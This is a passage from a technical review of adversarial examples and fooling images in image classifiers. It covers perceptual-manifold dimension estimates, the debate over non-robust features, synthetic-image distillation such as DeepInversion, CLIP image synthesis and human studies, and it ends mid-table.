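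The second estimate, the two-nearest-neighbour (2NN) dimension, compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, with its distance to the next nearest, $r_2$. On a $d$-dimensional surface, the median of $r_2 / r_1$ is $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.0014 in 500, so in high dimensions the two neighbours are almost equally far away. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with $d$, and with too few the estimate is too low, so Salvatore and colleagues report their large 2NN values as lower bounds.

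### Thousands of dimensions against about twenty

The CIFAR-10 network in the table is undefended. It classifies 94.78% of clean photographs correctly, but none under attack. The ImageNet network is a standard ResNet-50. Salvatore and colleagues tested nine of its classes and lowered the confidence threshold to 0.8 for those tests.

| Network | Pixel values | Participation ratio, samples | Participation ratio, photographs | 2NN, samples | 2NN, photographs |
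|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |
| CLIP, small images of "cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so they conclude that networks confidently assign to a class exponentially many images that people would not put there.

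For CLIP, the perceptual manifold of a caption is the set of images whose similarity score with the caption is at least 0.6. White noise scores about 0.25 against a simple caption, and a photograph that fits the caption scores only about 0.3. The threshold therefore excludes typical photographs of a bedroom from the set for "a photo of a bedroom". All the samples that Salvatore and colleagues show look like noise.

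As a control, Salvatore and colleagues also used a caption of random letters that begins "kjdbfkw". Its samples had the same dimension, within statistical error, as those for "a photo of a bedroom", so the dimension of CLIP's samples doesn't depend on whether the caption means anything.

The comparison with people is less direct than the table suggests, because people can recognise much more than what cameras record. For example, they would still recognise a cat surrounded by static. If static filled half of every CIFAR-10 picture, the participation ratio of a class would rise from about 10 to about 50, assuming typical pixel variances. That is still far below 3,060, but it means that photographs give too low a figure for everything people would call a cat.

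### From a large set to a small perturbation

Salvatore and colleagues explain adversarial examples geometrically. A thick slab that nearly fills a room is close to every point in it, while a line is far from most of them. Similarly, they argue, if the set of images a network confidently labels "cat" spreads through nearly every direction of image space, any photograph of a dog must lie close to that set, and a small change can move the photograph into it. On this view, a search that starts from noise and an attack that starts from a photograph both end in the same oversized set.

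They make the argument precise with a simple model, in which the perceptual manifold is a filled ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions and a random centre. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D - d}{6} + \max\left(0, \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6 to the squared distance. The second term is for images that stick out beyond the ellipsoid in the directions it does have.

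For CIFAR-10, $D$ is 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues draw the radii evenly between 6 and 30, so that the full-dimensional ellipsoid has roughly the volume they estimate for an undefended network's perceptual manifold. When $d$ is 20, the formula gives a distance of 509, almost the same as the distance of 512 between two random images. They report that the distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as $d$ rises to 3,072.

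The figure of 50 comes from their simulation, whereas the formula gives about 11. Radii between 6 and 30 have a root mean square of 19.3, and at full dimension $\sqrt{d/6}$ is 22.6, so the formula's result is (22.6 − 19.3)². The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius 19.3, but an ellipsoid with these radii is much narrower in some directions, and random images lie further outside it in those directions. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid gives about 51, which agrees with the simulation.

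Even the smaller distance is well beyond the usual perturbation budget. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves a picture by a squared distance of only 3, or an ordinary distance of 1.7, while the full-dimensional ellipsoid is about 7 away in ordinary distance. The model shows which way the effect goes, but its ellipsoid is too far away for a typical attack to reach.

It also shows that dimension alone doesn't determine distance. A ball of radius 1 in all 3,072 dimensions has the highest possible dimension, yet the formula gives it an average squared distance of 468. Dimension doesn't determine volume either. Halving every side of a 3,072-dimensional cube leaves its dimension unchanged and divides its volume by $2^{3072}$. The argument from "high-dimensional" to "close to everything" therefore also requires the set to be wide, which has to be measured.

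### Eighteen networks of differing robustness

If the account is right, networks that resist attacks better should have perceptual manifolds that are lower-dimensional and farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them defended networks from the RobustBench leaderboard.

Both held. As robust accuracy rose, the average participation ratio fell from about 3,060 to about 250, and the 2NN dimension fell from at least 500 to about 150. The squared distance from the starting noise to the sample rose from near zero to about 600. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

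The samples also changed in appearance. The table describes four of the networks, with the participation ratios given for particular classes.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | about 3,060 | noise |
| Wong 2020 | 43.21% | 3,016 (frog) to 1,397 (dog) | unrecognisable |
| Wu 2020 | 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | recognisable dog and horse |
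| Peng 2023 | 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | recognisable horse, dog and deer |

The recognisable pictures are synthetic inputs made from static, but they are not fooling images. They appear only for the classes with the lowest dimensions in the most robust networks. Even those networks differ from people, because the main directions in which their samples vary match those of photographs barely better than chance. On ImageNet, the best samples show textures and parts of objects.

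The second row of the table fits poorly with the claim that robustness requires low dimension. The network in that row still classifies 43% of test photographs correctly under attack, yet its set for "frog" has nearly the same participation ratio as the set for a network with no robustness. A network can evidently become much more robust while the dimension of at least some classes hardly changes.

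The fixed threshold also complicates the comparison. The robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test photographs they classify correctly, while undefended networks often exceed 95%. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore below an undefended network's usual confidence on such photographs but well above a robust network's. This stricter requirement for robust networks may partly explain both the drop in dimension and the longer distance. A fairer test would set each network's threshold relative to its confidence on ordinary photographs.

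For the more robust networks, Salvatore and colleagues also sometimes had to add noise or momentum to the gradient ascent, and for two combinations of network and class the search never succeeded. The distances are upper bounds, because gradient ascent may not find the nearest point of the set. If it took a less direct path on a robust network, that network's perceptual manifold would seem farther away than it is.

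### How much of the dimension comes from the starting noise?

Each climb starts from a different random image, and a million random images already spread out in every direction. If the climbs change the images very little, the samples will have a high dimension whatever the shape of the perceptual manifold.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive how the participation ratio depends on the number of samples. For $N$ images of pure noise with $D$ pixel values, their result reduces to

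$$\frac{1}{d_{PR}} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{D}$$

With a million images, this gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 and over 130,000. By this measure, the samples from the undefended networks are practically indistinguishable from images that no network has altered. The figure for full-size CLIP images is slightly higher than expected from a million noise images.

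The 2NN estimates are close to what random images would give. Distances between random images vary so little that, by a rough calculation, a million of them would have a 2NN dimension of about 470 at CIFAR-10 size and 3,500 at ImageNet size. The reported lower bounds are 500 for the undefended CIFAR-10 network and 3,450 for CLIP. Salvatore and colleagues also found that samples from undefended networks have a flat frequency spectrum, like white noise, whereas photographs have much more power in coarse structure than in fine detail.

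Different starting points could give a completely different dimension, even if the network and its perceptual manifold were the same. If each climb began with a plain colour chosen at random, the starting points would have three degrees of freedom, for red, green and blue. A climb without added randomness can't add more, so the samples would form a set of at most three dimensions. If every such climb started from the same grey image, it would produce the same sample a million times, and the dimension would be zero.

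As Salvatore and colleagues added samples, the participation ratio levelled off for every network except the undefended ImageNet network and CLIP. That rules out too few samples as a problem for the CIFAR-10 figures, but the ratio would also level off for pure noise. They repeated the climbs from photographs, but only to measure distance, so they didn't test whether the dimension changes with the starting point. The control with random letters doesn't show whether it does either, because we would also expect a real caption and a meaningless one to give equal dimensions if the starting noise determined the result.

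The starting noise alone can't explain the participation ratios, because the climbs on robust networks began with the same kind of noise and ended with ratios of around 250. The ratio is better described as a measure of how much of that noise remains after the climb. Nearly all of it remains on an undefended network, where tiny changes are enough to reach 90% confidence, but much less remains on a robust network, where the changes are large and push the images in similar directions.

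On this reading, the method itself partly produces the link between dimension and distance. A short climb leaves the sample close to its starting point, so the distance is small, and leaves the noise almost intact, so the dimension is high. Both results then occur because undefended networks are easy to push from random noise to near-certainty.

The check with photographs is more relevant to adversarial examples. Across networks, the distance from a photograph to the set of confident "truck" images closely followed the distance from noise, and was consistently a little shorter. This supports the idea that the same network property makes both fooling images and adversarial examples easy to produce. But it doesn't explain either of them, because a network is robust when the regions of other classes are far from photographs. Finding longer distances in robust networks is therefore largely a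 repeat measurement of robustness.

Training can also change one of the two distances much more than the other. On CIFAR-10, Hein and colleagues' ACET training lowered confidence on optimised noise much more than on adversarial examples, so it moved the confident regions away from noise much more than away from photographs.

### Measurements that start from photographs

Two of the three researchers had measured nearly the same set before, with a method that uses no noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took a flat slice in random directions through a training photograph of another class, then searched the slice for an image that the network confidently assigned to the target class. In ordinary space, two random lines usually miss each other, but a line and a plane usually meet, because their dimensions add up to three. Similarly,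 if a random $d$-dimensional slice of the $D$-dimensional input space is just large enough to contain confident images of a class, the set of those images has an effective dimension of about $D - d$.

For a CIFAR-10 network and a confidence threshold of 50%, the set of inputs assigned to each class had an effective dimension above 3,000, out of a possible 3,072, so noisy starting points aren't the only reason the dimension is high. But this effective dimension also depends on the set's size and its distance from the photograph, so it isn't the same as the participation ratio.

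Fort and colleagues found the opposite relation between dimension and robustness to the one in the 2026 study. Across many networks, those with higher-dimensional sets were more robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. Networks trained on more photographs also had higher-dimensional sets, while networks trained on shuffled labels, which learn nothing general, had lower-dimensional ones. The two studies don't contradict each other, because recognising a blurred cat is a different ability from resisting an attacker. But a low dimension is not a sign of a better network in general, and a user may want a cat set that covers more blurred and noisy cats.

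Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, examined inputs closer to the photographs. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, they searched for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, then the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and it was usually short along random combinations of these directions too. For an ordinary network, the changes were still hard to see at the 50th direction.

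This is direct evidence that wrong answers surround a photograph on many sides, as the geometric account requires. It covers 50 of the 3,072 directions, so it can't show whether the wrong classes fill nearly all of the space. Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training moves the boundaries farther away and makes them flatter, and that the training method matters much more than the network's design or accuracy.

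### Does lowering the dimension make a network robust?

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become robust until the dimension of their perceptual manifolds falls towards that of humans. Their evidence is a correlation across 18 networks, none of which was trained to lower the dimension directly. Adversarial training could by itself produce both robustness and lower dimension, in which case the lower dimension would be a by-product of robustness. This training makes a network ignore small scattered changes, which protects its classification of photographs. It also means that an image optimized from noise needs larger, more coherent structures before the network's confidence rises.

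There is some evidence that a property related to dimension can be both a cause and an effect of robustness. In robust networks, the pixel changes that would most raise a class's probability tend to look to people like features of that class. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) cites earlier work in which training a network directly to have such recognisable gradients also made it more robust. A similar experiment for dimension would be to train a network with a penalty on a high participation ratio and no adversarial examples, then attack it.

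Haldar et al. (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, instead blame training that stops before the network has settled in directions that lead away from the data. They tested this by changing the training, and found that training for longer, or using an optimiser that draws on second-order information about the loss, made networks significantly more robust without adversarial training. Measuring the perceptual manifolds of these networks would help to separate the two explanations, since a gain in robustness with no drop in dimension would count against Salvatore and colleagues' explanation. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, trace the weakness to the way networks compress features, and prove that robustness can get worse as the number of input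 values grows.

The number of pixels does matter in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same high-resolution pictures to several sizes and attacked networks trained at each size. Attacks on larger pictures needed a smaller average change per pixel, and aiming for a particular wrong class required only slightly more change.

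Older geometric theories predict this by assuming that each class is spread smoothly over image space, so that most of its pictures lie near a boundary. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that this assumption is false for real classes. As resolution rises, the share of the space that a class of photographs occupies shrinks exponentially, which in principle allows a robust classifier. This fits Salvatore and colleagues' view that the problem is the space networks assign to each class, not the photographs themselves. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the vulnerability comes from geometry and how much from the design of the networks.

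## Training new networks on adversarial examples and on synthetic images

Distance and dimension describe where an input lies, but not whether it contains anything the original network learned from its training data. To find out, researchers have trained new networks only on adversarial examples or synthetic images and tested them on ordinary photographs. If such a network does well, its training inputs and their labels must have contained information that also applies to real photographs.

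### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, ran this test with adversarial examples. They built the new training set in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a target class for each training photograph.
3. Change the photograph so that the network assigns it to the target class. The change is at most 0.5 in the L2 norm, or about 2 levels out of 255 for a typical value.
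4. Store the altered photograph with the target class as its label.

In one version they picked the targets at random. In the other they shifted every class to the next one on the list, so every cat got the label "deer". Nearly all the labels in either set look wrong to a person. The table shows how often a new network trained only on one of these sets correctly classified unaltered test photographs.

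| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Shifted targets are the harder test, because a network that learned the visible shape of a cat from this set would classify every test cat as a deer.

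Ilyas and colleagues attribute the result to non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse. They define a feature $f$ as any number computed from a picture, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, its usefulness without and with an attacker is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \, f(x)\,] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \, f(x + \delta)\Big]$$

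A feature is non-robust if its usefulness is clearly positive without an attack but negative under one. Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs using two measurements. Face shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a variance of 1 within each class. A faint fur texture averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a variance of 0.0025 within each class. After scaling, the usefulness of shape is 0.71 and that of texture is 0.89, so texture is the better guide. If an attacker can shift either measurement by 0.2, the usefulness of shape drops to 0.57 and that of texture to −0.89.

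Training that rewards only accuracy does not discourage a network from using the texture. On this account, the attack in step 3 adds a faint deer texture to photographs of cats, and the new network learns to associate that texture with the label "deer". This association also works on photographs of real deer. The account would also explain transfer if different networks learn the same textures. Ilyas and colleagues checked this with five network designs. The designs that learned more from the relabelled set were also fooled more often by the original adversarial examples.

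### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other adversarial examples carry no such information. His attack uses ten extra networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, trained like the target network $f$ but from different random starts. Each step moves the picture towards the wrong class $t$ for $f$ and towards the correct class $y$ for the others:

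$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_k - \alpha\big(\nabla_x L(f, x_k, t) + \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_i \nabla_x L(f_i, x_k, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the stated class. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels per value:

| Attack | Fools a separately trained network | New network gives correct class | New network gives shifted class |
|---|---|---|---|
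| Ordinary PGD | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Both attacks fooled their target network more than 98% of the time. But a network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned to link what people see in each picture to its wrong label, such as a cat to "deer", so it misclassified almost every test photograph.

He also showed that overfitting alone can produce adversarial examples. He used a task in which every reasonable feature is robust, telling nearly black images from nearly white ones, and trained a network until it had memorised the labels, 10% of which were wrong. A change of 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1, was then enough to alter the network's answer on almost every test image. A simple linear classifier would withstand changes of 0.9.

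Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept this in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), and say they never meant that every adversarial example comes from useful features. They claim only that fixing a network's flaws won't remove the examples that come from useful features.

The share of each kind depends on the perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) first repeated the earlier experiments and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary attacks and 11.3% and 7.8% for non-transferring ones. They then trained four more copies of each attacked network and measured how much an adversarial example changed the copies' average output. A score of 1 means the change was as large as the difference between two ordinary photographs from the two classes, and a score near 0 means that only the attacked network was fooled.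 The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.1.

| Largest change per value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Flaws peculiar to one network account for many of the smallest successful attacks on an ordinary network, but for almost none of those at the usual budget of 8/255. Sharpness-aware training, a method of finding weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, removes many of these flaws but doesn't make the learned features harder to manipulate. Manipulating them takes an average change of 0.013 per value with or without sharpness-aware training, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

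Crawford and colleagues also altered both kinds of example with the flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of the non-transferring ones returned to the correct class. A consistency check like Kalita and Singh's should therefore catch the non-transferring kind more easily.

### Can a training set make a network robust?

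If non-robust features come from the data, removing them from the data should help. Ilyas and colleagues tried this by starting from a random training photograph and changing it until its internal features $g$, in an adversarially trained network, matched those of another photograph $x$:

$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

The new picture has the same label as $x$. Kumano and colleagues' feature-matching attack had a similar goal, but started from a blank image. A network trained normally on the new pictures had some resistance to attack, though less than the network used to make them. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the newly trained network's accuracy under attack was 42.2% at 3/255, against 3.7% for a network trained on the original photographs. At 8/255 it was 2.0%, against 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

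According to Crawford and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) takes this gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough. Measurements by Crawford and colleagues suggest that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features, since over 90% of the successful attacks on it at 8/255 also changed its copies' answers. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a possible reason. Many non-robust features may respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose, so a picture that still shows the dog would also contain those features.

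### What the original network's labels pass on

The random-target result has a second possible source. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the relabelled sets using only ten features that he could prove were robust. It scored 23.5% with random targets and 6.8% with shifted ones. Some of the 63.3% in the random version may therefore come from robust features. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, which is the result for ImageNet.)

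An example from Engstrom and colleagues shows how a network can learn from a robust feature even when the new labels are random. The feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack moves it by 0.1 toward the new label. Random labels start out uncorrelated with the feature, so the attack raises the correlation from 0 to 0.1, and a network can learn from that. If the labels are shifted instead, so that cats and dogs swap, the attack only moves the correlation from −1 to −0.9, and the feature still indicates the original class. The shifted version is therefore better evidence for non-robust features.

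In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, had it label the training photographs, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on those unaltered photographs and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test set correctly. In another experiment, Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly, and 94.5% when Wallace first gave the clothing pictures the average brightness and contrast of the digits.

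Wallace describes all this as distillation, the standard technique of training a student network to copy a teacher network's answers. Engstrom and colleagues reply that a student can do well only if the teacher's answers depend on features that hold for real pictures, which is what they had already claimed. They add that distillation by itself can't explain Nakkiran's result, because his examples were also labeled with the teacher's answers, yet a network trained on them learned almost nothing useful.

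In the clothing experiment, a student learned most of the digit network's ability from pictures of clothes, which lie far outside the distribution of handwritten digits. A student's accuracy therefore measures how much the inputs and their labels reveal about the teacher, and it can be high even when the inputs, including synthetic ones, are far from the training data.

### DeepInversion: using the statistics a network keeps

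Distillation normally needs real photographs. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, replaced them with images made from the teacher. Their method, DeepInversion, starts from Gaussian noise $\hat{x}$ and minimises

$$L(\hat{x}, y) + \alpha_{1} R_{\text{TV}}(\hat{x}) + \alpha_{2} R_{\ell_2}(\hat{x}) + \alpha_{3} R_{\text{feature}}(\hat{x})$$

The first term is the teacher's loss for a chosen class $y$, and by itself it produces a fooling image. $R_{\text{TV}}$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and $R_{\ell_2}$ penalises large values. These two come from DeepDream, a well-known method of feature visualisation, in which researchers build images to see what a network responds to. The new term is

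$$R_{\text{feature}}(\hat{x}) = \sum_l \|\mu_l(\hat{x}) - \mu_l\|_2 + \sum_l \|\sigma^2_l(\hat{x}) - \sigma^2_l\|_2$$

where $\mu_l(\hat{x})$ and $\sigma^2_l(\hat{x})$ are the means and variances of the features in layer $l$ over a batch of synthetic images. The targets $\mu_l$ and $\sigma^2_l$ are the averages that the network recorded during training. Most convolutional networks have batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature by its mean and variance and store both for later use. A ResNet-50 stores about 53,000 such numbers.

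Matching the activation statistics of the training data pulls the synthetic images towards that data, because the easiest ways to reach high confidence produce abnormal features. Suppose a unit that responds to fine edges averages 0.2 over photographs. If static raises the "cat" score by driving that average to 3, the penalty for this unit grows, and the search has to find another way to raise the score. Matching the statistics of early layers restricts colour and texture, and matching those of later layers restricts larger parts of objects.

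However, the constraint is loose because it applies to a whole batch (256 images on CIFAR-10), so a single image can still be unusual. It also treats each feature separately, unlike the Mahalanobis distance.

An adaptive version adds a fourth term, $1 - \text{JS}(p_{\text{teacher}}, p_{\text{student}})$, where JS measures how much the two networks' answers differ. The term favours images that the student still gets wrong. The table gives the students' accuracy on real CIFAR-10 photographs.

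| Loss used to make the images | VGG-11 teaching VGG-11 | ResNet-34 teaching ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Class loss only | 13.55% | 13.61% |
| With the two pixel penalties | 36.59% | 29.98% |
| With stored statistics (DeepInversion) | 84.16% | 91.43% |
| With student disagreement (adaptive) | 90.78% | 93.26% |
| The teacher itself | 92.34% | 95.42% |

The ResNet-34 teacher assigned the intended class to the sample images that Yin and colleagues show from every method, so its classifications don't indicate which images will be useful for training a student. The images' appearance doesn't indicate this either. An earlier method trains a generator to produce images for the teacher. Yin and colleagues compare these images to fooling images because people can't recognise them, but a student trained on them reached 92.22% accuracy.

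On ImageNet, a new ResNet-50 trained on 140,000 DeepInversion images reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 77.26% for its teacher. A shorter training run reached 68.0%, while training under the same conditions on 127,000 real photographs from another dataset, MS COCO, reached 72.3%. The synthetic images were therefore good training data, but not quite as good as real photographs of other scenes.

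Tests on networks that weren't used to make the images give better evidence that the images are near the training data. Four other ImageNet networks assigned between 80.1% and 94.4% of the DeepInversion images to the intended class, but only 6.7% to 28.0% of the DeepDream images. Yin and colleagues don't report how far the images are from the nearest training photographs, but they note that the backgrounds are simplified, often to plain green for grass or blue for ocean.

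### Recognisable objects from a robust classifier

Adversarial training can have a similar effect without the extra penalties. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used PGD to raise the score of a chosen class in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. This produced recognisable animals and objects, although the ImageNet network was only 45% accurate.

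The cat and dog example suggests why. For two classes with bell-curve features, the best linear classifier gives each measurement a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance, which is 1 for shape and 40 for texture. Gradient ascent changes each measurement in proportion to its weight, so it mostly adds texture. Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training of such a classifier leaves the means alone but replaces each variance $\sigma^2$ with a larger one:

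$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

Here $1/\lambda$ grows with the perturbation budget. If $\lambda$ is 1, the variances become 2.62 and 1.05, and the weights become 0.38 and 0.095. Gradient ascent now changes shape four times as much as texture.

Real networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how adversarial training changes them. *MAGIC* (2022) contrasts the view that it teaches more high-level features with a conjecture that it keeps gradients closer to the manifold of natural images. Under either explanation, the gradients are useful for generating images. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), a diffusion model produced better images when guided by a robust classifier than when guided by an ordinary classifier.

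Santurkar and colleagues started each search with a random sample from a bell curve fitted to real photographs of the target class, so their pictures were not made from the model alone. The samples already had roughly the right colours and layout. But that can't be the whole reason the final pictures were recognisable, because Salvatore and colleagues got recognisable animals from the most robust networks when they started from pure noise.

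How close Santurkar and colleagues' pictures come to real ones depends on the measure. On ImageNet, their inception score was 259, better than the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, but their Fréchet inception distance was much worse, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that the inception score rises when another network classifies images confidently, and that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which transfer between networks. A high inception score is therefore weak evidence that an optimised image is realistic.

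### Two kinds of image from CLIP

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, changed neither the network nor its training. They used ordinary CLIP models and raised the similarity between an image and a caption, as Salvatore and colleagues did later. The difference lies in how they store the image:

$$I = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Each $P_r$ is an image of $r$ by $r$ pixels, with $r$ ranging from 1 to 224. The method enlarges them to full size, adds them together and adjusts them all at once. Each of its 100 steps averages the gradient over three CLIP models and over 32 copies of the image, which are randomly shifted and have some noise added.

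The chain rule explains part of the effect. Suppose brightening the whole picture would help slightly, with the same gradient $g$ at each of the 50,176 positions in one colour channel. Ordinary gradient ascent changes each pixel in proportion to $g$. The single value in the 1 by 1 picture has a gradient of $50{,}176\,g$, the sum over all positions, and changing it changes every pixel together. The gradients for static have random signs and largely cancel in the sum, so broad shapes grow much faster than static.

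The results include recognisable volcanoes, winter streets and national flags. Their frequency spectrum falls off as $1/f^2$, as it does in photographs. When Fort and Whitaker optimised the pixels directly, they got noise-like patterns. Adding the shifts, the noise and the extra models gave some structure but no coherent picture. The pictures looked natural only with the multi-resolution storage.

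CLIP thus assigns high similarity both to static and to pictures that people recognise, and the search method determines which one it produces. The training data influenced the outcome only through the model, but Fort and Whitaker added a preference for broad shapes that CLIP doesn't supply. Quality varied between runs and captions, some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason, and Fort and Whitaker have no full theory of why the method avoids static. They report no feature distance or Fréchet inception distance, so the evidence that the images are near the training data is the images' appearance and spectrum.

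Images made from a classifier can also serve as perturbations, as Mopuri and Garg's optimised noise did. In *Efficient Visualization of Neural Networks with Generative Models and Adversarial Perturbations*, Karagounis (2024) trained a generator to produce an image for each ImageNet class, guided only by the classifier. Adding a faint copy of one of these images to photographs changed VGG16's answer 30% of the time when no pixel value changed by more than 10 levels, and 94.5% of the time when the limit was 35. He didn't test random noise of the same strength, so it is unclear how much of the effect at 35 levels comes from the class pattern.

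### Confident answers from five per cent of the pixels

Useful patterns that people can't see also exist in unaltered photographs. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the pixels a network needs to keep the same classification. They blanked out pixels one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least. On CIFAR-10, they kept the last 5% of pixels, about 51 of 1,024, in their original colours.

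A ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of the reduced test pictures correctly, almost the same share as for full photographs, and its mean confidence was slightly higher. Four people shown such pictures classified 19.2% correctly. On ImageNet, the pixels needed for 90% confidence often lay outside the object. In a picture of a pizza they traced the plate and the table, and in a picture of a traffic light they were in the sky.

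Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation. To check whether the pixels were useful only to one network, they trained new networks on the reduced pictures alone. The new networks reached 92% to 95% accuracy on reduced CIFAR-10 test pictures. On ImageNet, with 10% of the pixels, accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 77.5% for a network that used full photographs.

These figures may overstate how much information the pixels themselves contain. The original network's answer guided the choice of pixels in the test pictures too, so the pixels' positions could reveal the class, much as labels passed on information in Wallace's experiments. Choosing pixels at random avoids this problem, and networks trained on a random 5% of pixels still scored 50% to 54%. Even a small, scattered share of the pixels contains a good deal of real information about the class.

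The experiment also shows that new networks can sometimes learn from inputs that fail to transfer. Another ResNet-18, already trained on full photographs, correctly classified only 25.8% of the first one's reduced pictures, yet new networks learned from such pictures easily. Crawford and colleagues' score relies on transfer, so it could count a real pattern as a flaw if only one network happened to use it.

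An adversarially trained network also showed overinterpretation, so resistance to small changes doesn't ensure that a network uses the parts of a picture that people would. Averaging several networks helped somewhat, since the average needed more pixels to stay confident. Blanking out a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing had the same effect. The blanking lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 95.2% to 94.2%, but raised its accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted ones from 75.1% to 80.4%.

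## People shown both kinds of image

An altered picture counts as an adversarial example only if people would still give it the original label, and a fooling image has to be unrecognisable to them. The makers of these images have mostly judged this by eye, but since 2018 several groups have tested it on volunteers.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its labels. In the first of eight experiments, about 200 people saw 48 of the 2014 pattern images, each with AlexNet's label for it and a label drawn at random from the other 47 images. People chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

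A random label can be easy to reject, since a golden blob that AlexNet classifies as a bagel looks nothing like a pinwheel. The second experiment therefore used AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel", as the alternative. Two more experiments showed all 48 labels at once, and one of these asked "What is this?" without mentioning the machine. In another, people saw eight images that looked like television static and picked the one that best matched a label. The last three experiments used adversarial examples with visible alterations. Zhou and Firestone did not test the panda, and they doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in it.

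The mean agreement in the table comes from a reanalysis by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

| Images and task | Choices | People above chance | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, random alternative | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
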